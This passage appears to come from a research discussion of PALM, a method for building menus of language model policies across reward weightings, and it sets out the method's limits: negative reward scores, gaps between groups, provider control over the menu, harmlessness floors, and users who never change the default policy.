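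All of these experiments chose from policies that already existed, though none used language models. A developer could do the same with a finished Pareto front of language model policies, since computing p-means of the expected rewards requires no more training. The method needs positive rewards, but many reward models give negative scores, and shifting those scores to make them positive can change which policy a p-mean selects.

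Nearly optimal welfare can also hide large differences between groups. In the running example, C alone achieves at least 93% of the best welfare for every p, so a portfolio with α = 0.9 needs no other policy. Yet C is a poor substitute for A for people in group 1, who get 0.55 from C and 0.90 from A.

### Who decides what is on the menu

A menu leaves the final choice to users, but the provider chooses the reward models, the tolerance and the training method. PALM also treats all weightings alike, so the menu can include a policy for a weighting that nobody holds, and a weighting that millions of people hold gets no closer a match than any other. A provider that knows how its users' weights are distributed might prefer a menu that minimizes the average shortfall, even though it would serve people with unusual preferences less well.

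A menu that covers every weighting also covers people who put no weight on harmlessness. In the running example, it has to contain A or a policy close to it. A provider that wants a minimum level of harmlessness has to remove policies below it afterwards or exclude some weightings from the start. This matters most when answers affect people other than the user, because those people have no say in which policy the user picks.

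Reward scores may also not show what users most want to know about the policies. For the safety task, Kim and colleagues asked three policies from a PALM menu whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. The policy for weights (1, 0) said it depends on your perspective, the one for (0, 1) said it is not wrong, and the one for (0.70, 0.30) said people generally consider it wrong. The third policy in an evenly spaced menu, (0.5, 0.5), gave almost the same answer as (0, 1). The PALM menu was more varied in this case, but nobody chose its three moral positions deliberately. A provider would have to read many such answers to describe the options honestly, which is easier with three policies than with thirty.

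Some uses don't allow a menu. A public notice or a statement on behalf of a group has to be the same for everyone, so somebody still has to choose a rule or hold a vote. The same is true of the default policy, which many users will probably never change.
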